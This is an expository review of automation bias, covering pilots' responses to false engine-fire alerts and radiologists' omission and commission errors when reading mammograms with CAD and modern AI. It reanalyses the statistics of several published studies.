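The 25% and 75% figures are therefore one crew out of four and three out of four. If the checklist had no effect and four of these eight crews were going to shut down the engine anyway, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 49% of the time. Comparing the paper crews with all eight electronic crews gives 55%.

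With four crews in each group, a difference could reach the usual 5% significance threshold only if every crew in one group shut the engine down and no crew in the other did. Even if the true shutdown rates were 25% and 75%, this would happen only about one time in ten. The study was too small to settle whether the checklist mattered, so the lack of a significant difference is no evidence that the checklist had no effect.

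Segal doubts that crews should be judged by whether they shut down the left engine. The birds struck just after take-off, and many training programmes teach pilots to solve problems on the ground where possible, so the best crews may be those that landed soonest. Five of the six crews that landed soonest had electronic checklists, but so did five of the six that shut down the left engine. The two findings are therefore equally likely to be due to chance, and the small numbers are as much a reason to dismiss one as the other.

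The observer also gave higher ratings to crews with the auto-sensed checklist. He was an experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit during the flights, so he could see which checklist each crew had, and his opinion of the new equipment may have affected his scores. The two other experts' ratings showed no systematic difference between the groups.

Mosier and colleagues concluded that making checklists more automatic discourages crews from gathering information. The crews that left both engines running discussed more information about the state of the aircraft, but this could also be because a crew that has shut down an engine has less left to decide. Segal found that the crews that shut an engine down did a larger share of their talking during the emergency. He suggests that crews with automated checklists may have spent some of that time discussing the automation itself, though he did not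 analyse what they said.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the pilots had one day to learn the electronic checklists, while the paper one followed a format they already knew from their airline. Unfamiliarity may explain part of any difference, and that part would shrink with practice.

### Whether shutting down the engine was prudent

A pilot might defend the shutdown by arguing that an ignored fire can destroy the aircraft, while an unnecessary shutdown usually only reduces thrust. By that reasoning, acting on a single warning is sensible even if it is probably false.

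How good this defence is depends on what the other indicators tell the pilot. Suppose, for illustration, that the message alone makes a fire 90% likely, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that each of the five other indicators would show a real fire 80% of the time and would never show a false one. If they are independent and all five look normal, the odds of a fire become

$$9\times 0.2^{5}\approx 0.003$$

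or about 1 to 350. The shutdown is then worthwhile only if ignoring a real fire is more than 350 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine.

The indicators may not be independent, though. A fire that has only just started might leave all of them unchanged. If the five always agree, they provide no more evidence than one, and the odds fall only to 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, a 64% chance of fire. Shutting down the engine would then be right on almost any view of how much harm each mistake would do. Whether the pilots were right therefore depends on how quickly a real fire would have shown on the other indicators. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they thought the absence of other signs was informative.

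This defence applies to pilots who looked at the indicators and judged the risk too great. It applies poorly to pilots who remembered confirming signs, because they did not think they were acting on a single doubtful message. A pilot who had not yet looked could argue that there was no time, but checking five indicators takes little time compared with the rest of the emergency.

The defence is weaker for the bird-strike flights, where a needless shutdown was far riskier. The left engine was recovering and the right one produced almost no thrust, so shutting down the left engine removed most of the aircraft's remaining power shortly after take-off. All twelve crews landed safely, but the six that shut down the left engine would have had little margin if the right one had failed completely.

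Pilots have also shut down the wrong engine in real flights. The Aviation Safety Network lists 17 such incidents, according to the business-aviation magazine BCA (2017). In one of the best-known, a British Midland Boeing 737 crashed in 1989, killing 47 people, after its left engine failed and the crew shut down the right one. The crew had received no automated directive to shut down the right engine.

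Such accidents show why the pilot experiments needed a better comparison group. Pilots who got no fire message would be a poor control, since hardly anyone shuts down an engine that seems normal. In a more informative control, some pilots would get the same false report from a person, such as a flight attendant who thinks she has seen flames. If those pilots shut the engine down just as often, the cause would be how pilots respond to any report of fire, rather than anything particular to the computer.

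The fire procedure on the British Midland aircraft required the crew to carry out the first steps from memory. Mosier and colleagues compared working from memory with working from a checklist, and concluded that asking crews to perform steps from memory also discourages them from gathering information. A drilled response can therefore cut short the search for evidence even when no computer is involved.

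## Cancers that computer-aided detection did not mark

Breast screening allows a better test of omission errors than the airline pilots' solo flights, which had no control condition. Researchers can have specialists read the same images with and without an aid, and a biopsy or a later screening round shows which women had cancer.

In breast screening, a specialist reader examines mammograms (breast X-rays) from women without symptoms and decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the M1000 ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) system that marks areas the reader may have overlooked. According to CancerNetwork's *FDA approves ImageChecker computer system*, studies showed that radiologists using it detected almost 88 of every 100 cancers, compared with about 80 without it.

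### How the software marked a mammogram

Second Look, a rival system, uses a laser scanner to turn the X-ray film into a digital image, and its software searches the image for two signs of cancer that its engineers specified in advance (FDA, *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, 2002). Later deep-learning systems learn such signs from examples.

- **Microcalcifications** are specks of calcium that show up as small bright spots. The software compares each spot with its surroundings, analyses its shape, and groups spots that lie within 3 millimetres of another. It keeps groups of more than three.
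- **Masses** are denser patches. The software looks for bright, roughly round areas in a coarser version of the image and compares their size and shape with reference values.

A final stage compares all the candidates from one woman's images and keeps those most likely to be malignant. The system then prints small copies of the images with a rectangle around each group of specks and an ellipse around each mass.

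The Second Look software marked 791 of 930 cancers (85%) that radiologists had detected on the same images. It marked only 62.7% of 177 cancers that radiologists had overlooked, which are the ones readers most need help finding.

The software also marked a lot of normal tissue. In a test with 120 women, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports an average of 2.8 marks per woman and at least one mark on 82% of the women without cancer. The same software marked only 16 of the 31 interval cancers, which are cancers found between two screening rounds.

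Suppose 6 of every 1,000 screened women have cancer, and CAD marks 5 of those cancers and places an average of two marks per woman. About one mark in 400 would be on a cancer. A reader who acted on every mark would recall nearly every woman, so readers have to learn to dismiss most marks.

### The rule for reading with marks

Under the instructions for Second Look, the radiologist was to read the films in the usual way and decide whether the woman needed further tests before looking at the printout and going back to the marked places. The FDA also cautioned readers not to change their minds about a suspicious area because the software had not marked it.

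If readers follow this rule, CAD can only add to the recalls made on the first reading, so a missing mark cannot cause an omission error. The FDA therefore stated that the potential for missed lesions does not increase when radiologists use the system "as labeled".

The rule could fail if a reader searches the images less carefully the first time because the software will check them, or if a reader who is unsure about an area dismisses it because the software did not mark it.

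The studies behind the approval could detect neither. The company ran Second Look on old images and counted its marks on cancers that had been overlooked. It then reduced the count to allow for marks that radiologists would have dismissed, and estimated that Second Look would cut missed cancers by at least 26.2%. No radiologist read those images with the marks, so the estimate assumes that the marks do no harm.

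In a second study, ten radiologists read 3,946 mammograms and recorded their decisions before and after seeing the computer's marks. They recommended further tests for 657 women before and 677 after. This comparison cannot show whether they read less carefully the first time because they knew the marks were coming. They had recommended further tests for 13.3% of women in the months before the study, compared with 16.6% on the first reading during it. That gives no sign of carelessness, though people may be more cautious when they know they are in a study.

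### A test set with many unmarked cancers

Paul Taylor and colleagues tested ImageChecker with 50 readers from the British screening programme. Each reader read the same 180 cases, including 60 cancers, with and without CAD, at least a week apart. The software made no significant difference to sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers recalled) or specificity (the share of women without cancer whom readers did not recall).

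A group of engineers and psychologists at City University London wanted to know how readers behaved when the software was wrong, but CAD had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers. They therefore built a new test set, which Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, describe. It had 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. CAD had missed 20 of the 30, leaving 9 without any mark and marking only the wrong places in the other 11. (The abstract gives the share of missed cancers as 50%, but the paper's own breakdown gives two-thirds.)

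Twenty readers from the trial read these cases with CAD. The researchers did not tell them that the software would miss far more cancers than it had in the trial. Ten readers returned a questionnaire, and four of them thought CAD had missed the same proportion as in the trial.

The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with about 80% in usual practice. To find out whether the software had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD, who recalled 68%. For the nine cancers that CAD did not mark, readers recalled 21% with CAD and 46% without it, so the error rate was 25 percentage points higher with CAD.

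Six senior readers then looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was. Based on their answers, the researchers judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. The table leaves out these six. Its last column is the odds of recall with CAD divided by the odds without it, calculated from the percentages.

| Type of case | Cases | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Ratio of odds |
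|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% | 0.47 |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 9 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Cancer, no marks | 5 | 33% | 54% | 0.42 |
| No cancer, with marks | 12 | 8% | 13% | 0.58 |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 6% | 12% | 0.47 |

Alberdi and colleagues treat the two rows of missed cancers as evidence of automation bias, and both differences are statistically significant. But the last column shows that the odds of recall were roughly half as high with CAD in every row, including the women without cancer. This is what one would expect if the 20 readers with CAD were more reluctant to recall anyone than the 19 without it. If missing marks had misled the readers, the odds should have fallen mainly for unmarked cancers, and not for cancers that CAD marked correctly.

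The two groups could easily have differed in this way, because the researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first and could not assign readers at random. The first group had twelve radiologists, one breast clinician and seven radiographers (technicians trained to read mammograms), and the second had six radiologists, six breast clinicians and seven radiographers.

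Missing marks may still have had some effect in the experiment. If the four unmarked cancers that were probably invisible are included again, the ratio for unmarked cancers falls from 0.42 to 0.31, lower than in any other row. But it is hard to know why readers recalled women whose cancers they could not see.

### The same readers with and without marks

The original trial avoids the problem of unequal groups because each reader saw every case both with and without CAD. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) sorted the trial's cancers by whether CAD had marked them correctly. Readers missed 57.1% of the cancers that CAD had not marked correctly when they read without it and 59.4% when they read with it, a difference of 2.3 points that could easily be chance. For correctly marked cancers, the miss rate fell from 14.0%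 without CAD to 12.4% with it.

Readers also changed their decisions between the two readings on about 14% of the cancers. Where CAD had missed the cancer, 89 decisions were worse with CAD and 73 were better. Where CAD had marked it correctly, 113 were worse and 147 were better. The difference between these patterns is statistically significant (p = 0.027), but the test treats the decisions as independent. Many of them concern the same cancer or come from the same reader, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

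A count of recalled women can also hide omission errors, since a reader may recall a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot elsewhere. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) checked 2,889 paper reports from the trial to see which spots the readers had noted. For cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall, about 13.5% of the recalls were for the wrong spot, both with and without CAD.

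The effect of CAD is clearer when each area of the image is analysed separately. With CAD, readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to note a cancerous area that the software had not marked correctly, and 1.6 points more likely to note one that it had. Both changes are statistically significant. Readers were also 4.9 points more likely to judge a harmless area suspicious when they could see a mark on it. Because readers could see the image as well as the mark, this looks like a commission error, although a cautious reader could reasonably take a second look at any marked area.

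These results are the best evidence that missing marks caused omission errors, and they suggest an effect of a few points, much smaller than the 25 points of the 2004 experiment. But the trial may understate the effect of a blank printout, because at most about six of its 60 cancers had no marks at all, so it mostly tested marks in the wrong place. A mark in the wrong place may draw the reader's eye away from the cancer or lead the reader to stop searching early (called satisfaction of search), while a blank printout suggests that there is nothing to find.

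### Whether CAD hurt the best readers

In Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, the group asked whether the trial's null result combined gains for some readers with losses for others. They scored each cancer's difficulty $d$ as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They scored each reader's ability $s$ as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that a reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. They then fitted a curve for the probability $p$ of a correct recall in each condition and took the difference:

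$$\text{impact}(d,s)=p_{\text{with CAD}}(d,s)-p_{\text{without CAD}}(d,s)$$

The researchers used the fitted curves to divide the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, then compared the actual decisions in these groups. With CAD, the 44 less able readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most able readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (3.4 to 25.7).

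Later papers sometimes report this result incompletely. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) write that CAD raised sensitivity by 0.016 for the least able readers and lowered it by 0.145 for the six most able, but they don't mention that each figure covers only some of the cancers.

The larger figure is open to doubt. It comes from 89 decisions, so a fall of 14.5 percentage points is about 13 decisions. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

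Regression to the mean is a further problem. People chosen for a very good score usually do less well the next time, because some of the score was luck. The six readers were chosen for their scores without CAD, and the same readings then served as the baseline. Without CAD, they recalled 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers. With CAD, they recalled about 26%. If the six were no better than the others on these cancers, luck would explain 11 points of the 14.5-point drop. Povyakalo and colleagues dismissed this possibility because ability and sensitivity were only weakly correlated across all the readers, but the problem arises from how they chose the six.

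The 2008 analysis avoided this problem by measuring readers' ability over both conditions. It still found that CAD made the most able 10–20% of readers worse at judging moderately difficult cancerous areas. But CAD had marked these areas correctly, so the readers' mistakes were not omission errors. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the best readers may have found the marks distracting, or may have seen so many false marks that a mark on a doubtful area made them less suspicious of it.

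### A missing mark as evidence

The City group's 2005 paper also describes observations of readers talking through their decisions, in the trial and in everyday screening. Some treated a missing mark as a reason not to recall a woman, although they had been instructed to use marks only to direct their attention. Over time, readers also formed ideas about what the software would and would not mark, and interpreted its output accordingly.

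So at least some readers had noticed an abnormality and then dismissed it, which resembles the discounting that Skitka looked for in her written scenarios. Readers may also have searched less carefully because they expected the software to catch what they missed. Alberdi and colleagues consider this plausible but found no evidence of it in their studies.

Whether it is a mistake to use a missing mark as evidence depends on how often the software leaves cancers and healthy cases unmarked:

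$$\text{odds of cancer after a blank printout}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{blank}\mid\text{cancer})}{P(\text{blank}\mid\text{no cancer})}$$

In the trial, 21 of the 120 cases without cancer (17.5%) had no marks, as did at most about six of the 60 cancers (10%). A blank printout therefore cut the odds of cancer by at least 43% (a likelihood ratio of at most 0.57). A marked printout raised the odds by only 10–15%, because most printouts had marks. Readers who gave more weight to blank printouts than to marked ones were therefore responding to real information.

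The rule against dismissing a spot because CAD did not mark it still makes sense when the reader is in doubt. Readers are in doubt mainly about cancers that are hard to see, and CAD correctly marked only 4 of the trial's 15 harder cancers. Even if the software never marked a harmless spot of the same kind, a missing mark would cut the odds of cancer by only 27%. That figure is rough because the trial had so few of these cancers, but it suggests that a missing mark is least informative about doubtful spots, where readers are most tempted to rely on it.

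There is also evidence that radiologists misjudge how much the absence of a mark lowers the odds of cancer. According to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology*, radiologists took account of the software's false alarm rate when it called a mammogram positive, but not when it called one negative. The rate matters for negative results too. If a system misses 10% of cancers and marks 20% of healthy cases, a negative result divides the odds of cancer by 8. If it misses the same share of cancers but marks 80% of healthy cases, a negative result only halves the odds.

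Alberdi and colleagues doubt that readers can follow an instruction to ignore missing marks, or that they should, since the marks carry information. They suggest teaching readers a procedure that gives a missing mark about the right weight, and adding a few fictitious cases with wrong CAD output to the normal workload to remind readers that the software makes mistakes. They also suggest tuning the software to the cancers that people tend to miss, even if it detects no more cancers overall.

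### Laboratory searches for rare targets

Between a third and a half of the cases in these tests were cancers, but cancer is rare in real screening. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that this may matter, because other studies have shown that radiologists read differently when disease is common. Laboratory experiments can make targets rare and still compare people with and without CAD on the same images.

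*The message matters*, a paper on searching for rare cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD), summarises experiments by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe and by Kunar and colleagues. People missed fewer cancers when CAD marked them correctly, but when CAD failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong place, they missed more than they did without CAD. Kunar's group calls this the over-reliance effect. Wrong marks also led to more false alarms, so people made errors of both omission and commission.

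These experiments support the view that missing marks cause omission errors. A general reluctance to recall could explain the 2004 results, but in these experiments it would also have increased misses on correctly marked cancers. The experiments are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a clinic, where readers have years of experience, earlier mammograms to compare, and often a colleague who reads the same images.

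### What happened in practice

CAD performed poorly in the large studies of everyday screening. Fenton and colleagues (2007) measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer receives a more suspicious reading than a randomly chosen woman without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Roy and colleagues give the study's values as 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

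Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared digital mammograms read with and without CAD in American practice and found that CAD did not improve accuracy. Radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

These studies cannot show that missing marks caused their results. Overall accuracy figures don't separate marked cancers from unmarked ones, and nobody in routine screening reads each mammogram a second time without CAD. Clinics with CAD may also have different patients and staff. Lehman compared the same radiologists with and without CAD, which removes some of these differences, but they read different women's mammograms in each case.

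The area under the curve also combines two kinds of mistake, missed cancers and recalls of women without cancer. According to the City group's 2008 paper, the loss of accuracy in Fenton's study showed up as lower specificity, meaning more recalls of women without cancer. Too many marks could have caused that without any omission errors.

Averages can also hide omission errors. Suppose that CAD marks 85% of cancers, and that using it raises readers' sensitivity by 2 percentage points for marked cancers but lowers it by 11 points for unmarked ones. The gain is 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points and the loss is 0.15 × 11 = 1.65 points, so overall sensitivity stays almost the same. A practice study would report that CAD had no effect on detection, although it had caused readers to miss about one in nine of the unmarked cancers.

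### The replies of CAD's defenders

The manufacturers instruct readers on the labels to search the films first and never to reverse a recall. Their main defence is that the software cannot cause a miss if readers do this, so any harm comes from misuse. That is true by definition, but readers in the British trial had been told to look at the films first, and some still took the absence of a mark as evidence against cancer. A realistic estimate of the software's effect has to include readers who don't follow the instructions.

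Defenders can also point to studies in which CAD helped. It increased cancer detection in Freer and Ulissey's study of 12,860 patients. Another 19 radiologists read the set in which CAD had marked only about half the interval cancers. They recalled 32.2% of the cancers without CAD and 42.1% with it, and 17 of them improved. This is a good reply to the 2004 experiment, because sensitivity rose even though the software missed many cancers here too.

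The radiologists also recalled more women who had no cancer, 23.9% with CAD compared with 16.9% without it. The odds of recall rose by a factor of about 1.5 both for women with cancer and for women without. CAD therefore made the radiologists more willing to recall women but no better at telling cancers from healthy breasts, and asking them to recall more women might have raised sensitivity just as much. In the 2004 experiment, the odds of recall were about half as high with CAD for both groups. On sensitivity alone, CAD would look helpful in one study and harmful in the other, but neither study shows that it changed how well people could tell cancers from healthy breasts.

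Another defence of CAD is that readers pay it too little attention. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD* describes a study in which radiologists correctly ignored most of about 600 false marks. Among 234 women without cancer, CAD increased recalls from 76 to 85. On this view, false marks do little harm, and the main harm comes from readers dismissing correct marks.

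The British trial supports this defence. Readers using CAD missed a correctly marked cancer 279 times in about 2,250 readings. Among cancers that CAD had not marked correctly, they had a net 16 more misses with CAD than without it. Alberdi and colleagues calculated in 2005 that sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points if readers had acted on every correct mark and kept all their unaided recalls. It actually rose by about half a point. Readers therefore missed many more cancers by overriding correct marks than through omission errors, at least in a trial where CAD marked most of the cancers.

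But readers can't just act on the correct marks, because correct and false marks look the same. The Diagnostic Imaging article also reports a warning from the radiologist Stamatia Destounis that when a radiologist sees something on one view and is undecided, CAD may sway them against further tests. In her study the software marked 65% of masses on only one view, so the view that raised the doubt could easily be the one without a mark.

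Regulators have since asked for more direct evidence. The FDA reclassified ImageChecker in February 2020, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. The current rule, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, requires manufacturers to show that such a device improves readers' performance, and to describe on the label how to read with it and when it may fail. But the performance test assumes that readers follow the instructions, so a device could pass it and still lead to omission errors among readers who dismiss a finding because the device did not mark it.

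## Breast screening with current AI

CAD marked suspicious areas on a mammogram but did not change how many people read the images. Current deep-learning systems also give the whole examination a score, which a screening programme can use to decide how many people, if any, read the images.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three uses of AI. The AI can replace one of the two radiologists who read every examination in many European programmes, a practice known as double reading. It can sort examinations by risk so that human readers spend less time on the low-risk ones (triage). Or it can advise a radiologist who is still deciding.

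When current AI misses a cancer, it returns a low score or the word "normal", whereas CAD left the cancer unmarked. If the radiologist then misses the cancer too, that is still an omission error, but the radiologist had an explicit result to check against the image, as with a wrong directive. When the AI is used for triage, there may be no radiologist to make that check.

### Wrong category suggestions

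Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested the advisory use of AI with a pretend system. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from negative (1) to biopsy-proven cancer (6), and the system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

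| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experience groups differed when the system suggested a higher category than the true one, overstating the suspicion of cancer. Inexperienced readers followed these suggestions most, with a mean "degree of bias" of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced readers. A category that is too high can lead to unnecessary follow-up or a biopsy. Following such a suggestion is a commission error, so the large drops in the table are not rates of missed cancers.

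AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* defines errors by their result, so diagnosing a normal mammogram as malignant is a commission error and passing a malignant one as normal is an omission error. Under Skitka's definition, accepting a category that is too low is also a commission error.

The table doesn't give an excess error rate either. Its baseline is the cases with correct suggestions, which probably helped the readers, and nobody rated the 12 cases with incorrect suggestions unaided. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of those 12 correctly without a suggestion, their excess error rate would be 40 percentage points instead of 60. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that the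 readings had no consequences for patients.

The readers might have deferred just as much to a colleague. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. The experiments on airline pilots lacked this comparison.

### An AI as the first reader

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared software with radiologists as first readers of real mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial system, Breast-SlimView, each marked suspicious areas independently. Four other radiologists then read every examination with a first reader's marks in view. They could accept marks, dismiss them or add their own, and their decision was final.

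For each second reader, the researchers chose at random whether the marks on a case came from the AI or from one of the five radiologists. They also chose at random whether to disclose the source. All marks appeared as the same kind of box so that second readers could not recognise the AI's marks by their appearance.

The results cover 1,760 readings, each of one breast by one second reader:

| What the first reader did | Readings | Second reader wrong |
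|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 32 (62%) |
| Marked a breast without cancer | 394 | 201 (51%) |
| Marked a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Passed a breast without cancer | 998 | 55 (6%) |

The second readers therefore repeated 62% of the first readers' misses and kept 51% of their false findings. The counts pool AI and human first readers, and the second readers never read the cases unaided, so these percentages can't be read as omission and commission rates. The cancers that a first reader misses are also harder to detect than average, so a second reader would have missed many of them even without any marks.

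The human first readers, who worked without marks, are the closest substitute for an unaided group. On average they missed 15.7% of cancers and raised a false alarm on 15.5% of breasts without cancer. Second readers who started from the AI's marks missed 14.8% and raised a false alarm on 20.5%. So a radiologist and the AI together missed about as many cancers as a radiologist alone and raised more false alarms. But the two groups were different people with different amounts of experience.

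The 32 repeated misses can be roughly split by whether the AI or a human read first. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a human did. If the cancers divided about evenly between the two, as the randomisation should have ensured, about 27 of the 45 final misses followed an AI reading and 18 a human one. In 13 of the 27, the AI had marked the cancer and the second reader dismissed it. That leaves about 14 omission errors after the AI missed a cancer and 18 after a human did. The AI and the human first readers had nearly the same sensitivity, so there is no sign that the AI's misses misled second readers more than a colleague's did.

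Sensitivity was lower with the AI because second readers overrode its correct marks. They dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked but none that a human had marked. Readers in the British trial also overrode correct marks from CAD.

Second readers also corrected the AI's errors more often than those of human first readers. With the correctness of the first reading held constant, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Sossavi and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to false alarms, so it provides evidence about commission errors but little about omissions.

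One reason may be that the AI's false alarms were easier to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its marks on benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits), but only 21% of its marks on benign masses. Scepticism about software also seems to have contributed, because telling second readers that the AI had made the marks increased their corrections from 13.6% to 19.1%. Sossavi and colleagues describe the last two percentages as shares of the first reader's errors, but their table shows 213 corrections of 446 errors, or 48%. The percentages are probably shares of all the AI's readings, because the reported test statistic fits 60 and 84 corrections in two groups of 440 readings. Even so, disclosure raised corrections by about 40%.

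The absolute rates don't apply to everyday screening. At a realistic cancer rate of 0.6%, the study's second readers would recall 20.8% of women after an AI reading and 16.8% after a human one, while German screening sites recall about 4%. The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the researchers tuned the AI to match the sensitivity of human readers, which produced many false alarms. The study's affiliations include Hera-MI, the company that makes the system.

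### Cancers that the AI did not flag

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had the same people read the same cancers with and without AI, which Sossavi's design did not do. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI system from Lunit, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had flagged.

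On the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, an excess error rate of 32 percentage points. On its 14 false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI, so readers were not simply following its marks.

These two results suggest that the 32-point drop in recall of unflagged cancers overstates the effect of the missing flags. Recall fell from 71% to 39% for the unflagged cancers, but it also fell from 79% to 61% for the falsely flagged healthy women. The odds of recall fell to about 0.26 and 0.42 times their unaided values, respectively. In the 2004 CAD experiment, people using the software also recalled fewer women, whatever it marked. If a general reluctance to recall had multiplied the odds by 0.42 in every case, readers would have recalled about 50% of the unflagged cancers, and the missing flags would account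 for only the remaining 11 points. These figures are approximate because they use medians.

The reluctance may come from the scores the system displays with its marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers recalled the woman when reading unaided, and two did so with the marks. A low score may reassure a reader who would otherwise have worried about the same spot. The drop could also be due to the order of the two rounds, since everyone read with the AI second.

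The eye-tracking measures changed much less than sensitivity did. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, down from 0.47. This 6% drop seems too small to explain most of the fall in sensitivity, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it less suspicious, though the study didn't test this directly. Average fixation time also fell slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The abstract reports this change for the AI's false alarms, but AuntMinnie reports it for the cancers the AI missed.

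According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the researchers saw changes in visual search only when the AI was wrong, but readers can't know in advance which suggestions are wrong. The test set also contained only six healthy cases that the AI had correctly passed, too few to show whether a clean result makes people search less.

Hall (2025) reports an earlier eye-tracking study with a more ordinary set of cases, in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without another system, Transpara. With the AI, they looked longer at the areas containing lesions, and their overall accuracy (area under the curve) was 4% higher. Sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change. An AI system can therefore look harmless in a test on ordinary cases even if readers do badly on the few cancers it misses.

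Those few cancers tend to be small. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers that the Lunit software missed and at least one person caught with 11 that the software caught and at least one person missed. The median size was 9 millimetres for the cancers the software missed and 21 millimetres for those it caught. Unaided readers would probably miss many of the smaller ones too.

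### The "normal" tag in German screening

PRAIM, the largest study of AI in everyday screening, can be used to check for omission errors outside the laboratory. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose to use a viewer with AI support. The study counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used it.

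The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

The safety net comes after the radiologist's own search, so it can weaken that search only if radiologists come to expect it. The normal tag comes before the search, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that such tags "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false recalls.

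Overall, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, after adjustment for which radiologists read the images and how the AI had classified them. Recall rates were about the same. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but in some cases the other radiologist might have flagged the cancer anyway. The number of cancers among the 1,156 rejected alerts will be known only after follow-up.

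The software also classified every examination in the control group without showing the result in the ordinary viewer. Radiologists can therefore be compared on normal-tagged examinations with and without the tag:

| Normal-tagged examinations | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

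The AI group found 20 cancers among its normal-tagged examinations, compared with about 36 expected at the control group's rate. If the two groups were comparable, the tag led radiologists to miss about 16 of those 36 cancers, or 44%. Taib's readers showed nearly the same proportional fall, from 71% to 39%. The agreement may well be coincidence, because a gap as wide as PRAIM's would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

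The groups may not be comparable, either. Eisemann and colleagues learned during the study that some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. For a time the AI viewer lacked a synchronised zoom, which helps with suspicious images. A radiologist who opened a normal-tagged examination and noticed something odd might have reported it in the other viewer, moving the cancer into the control group. The AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with normal-tagged examinations, which doesn't suggest that its radiologists had stopped searching. But cancers are so rare among these women that missing 16 would hardly change the recall rate.

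Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. This difference doesn't settle the question, because normal-tagged images are easier and reading times could not be measured in the control group.

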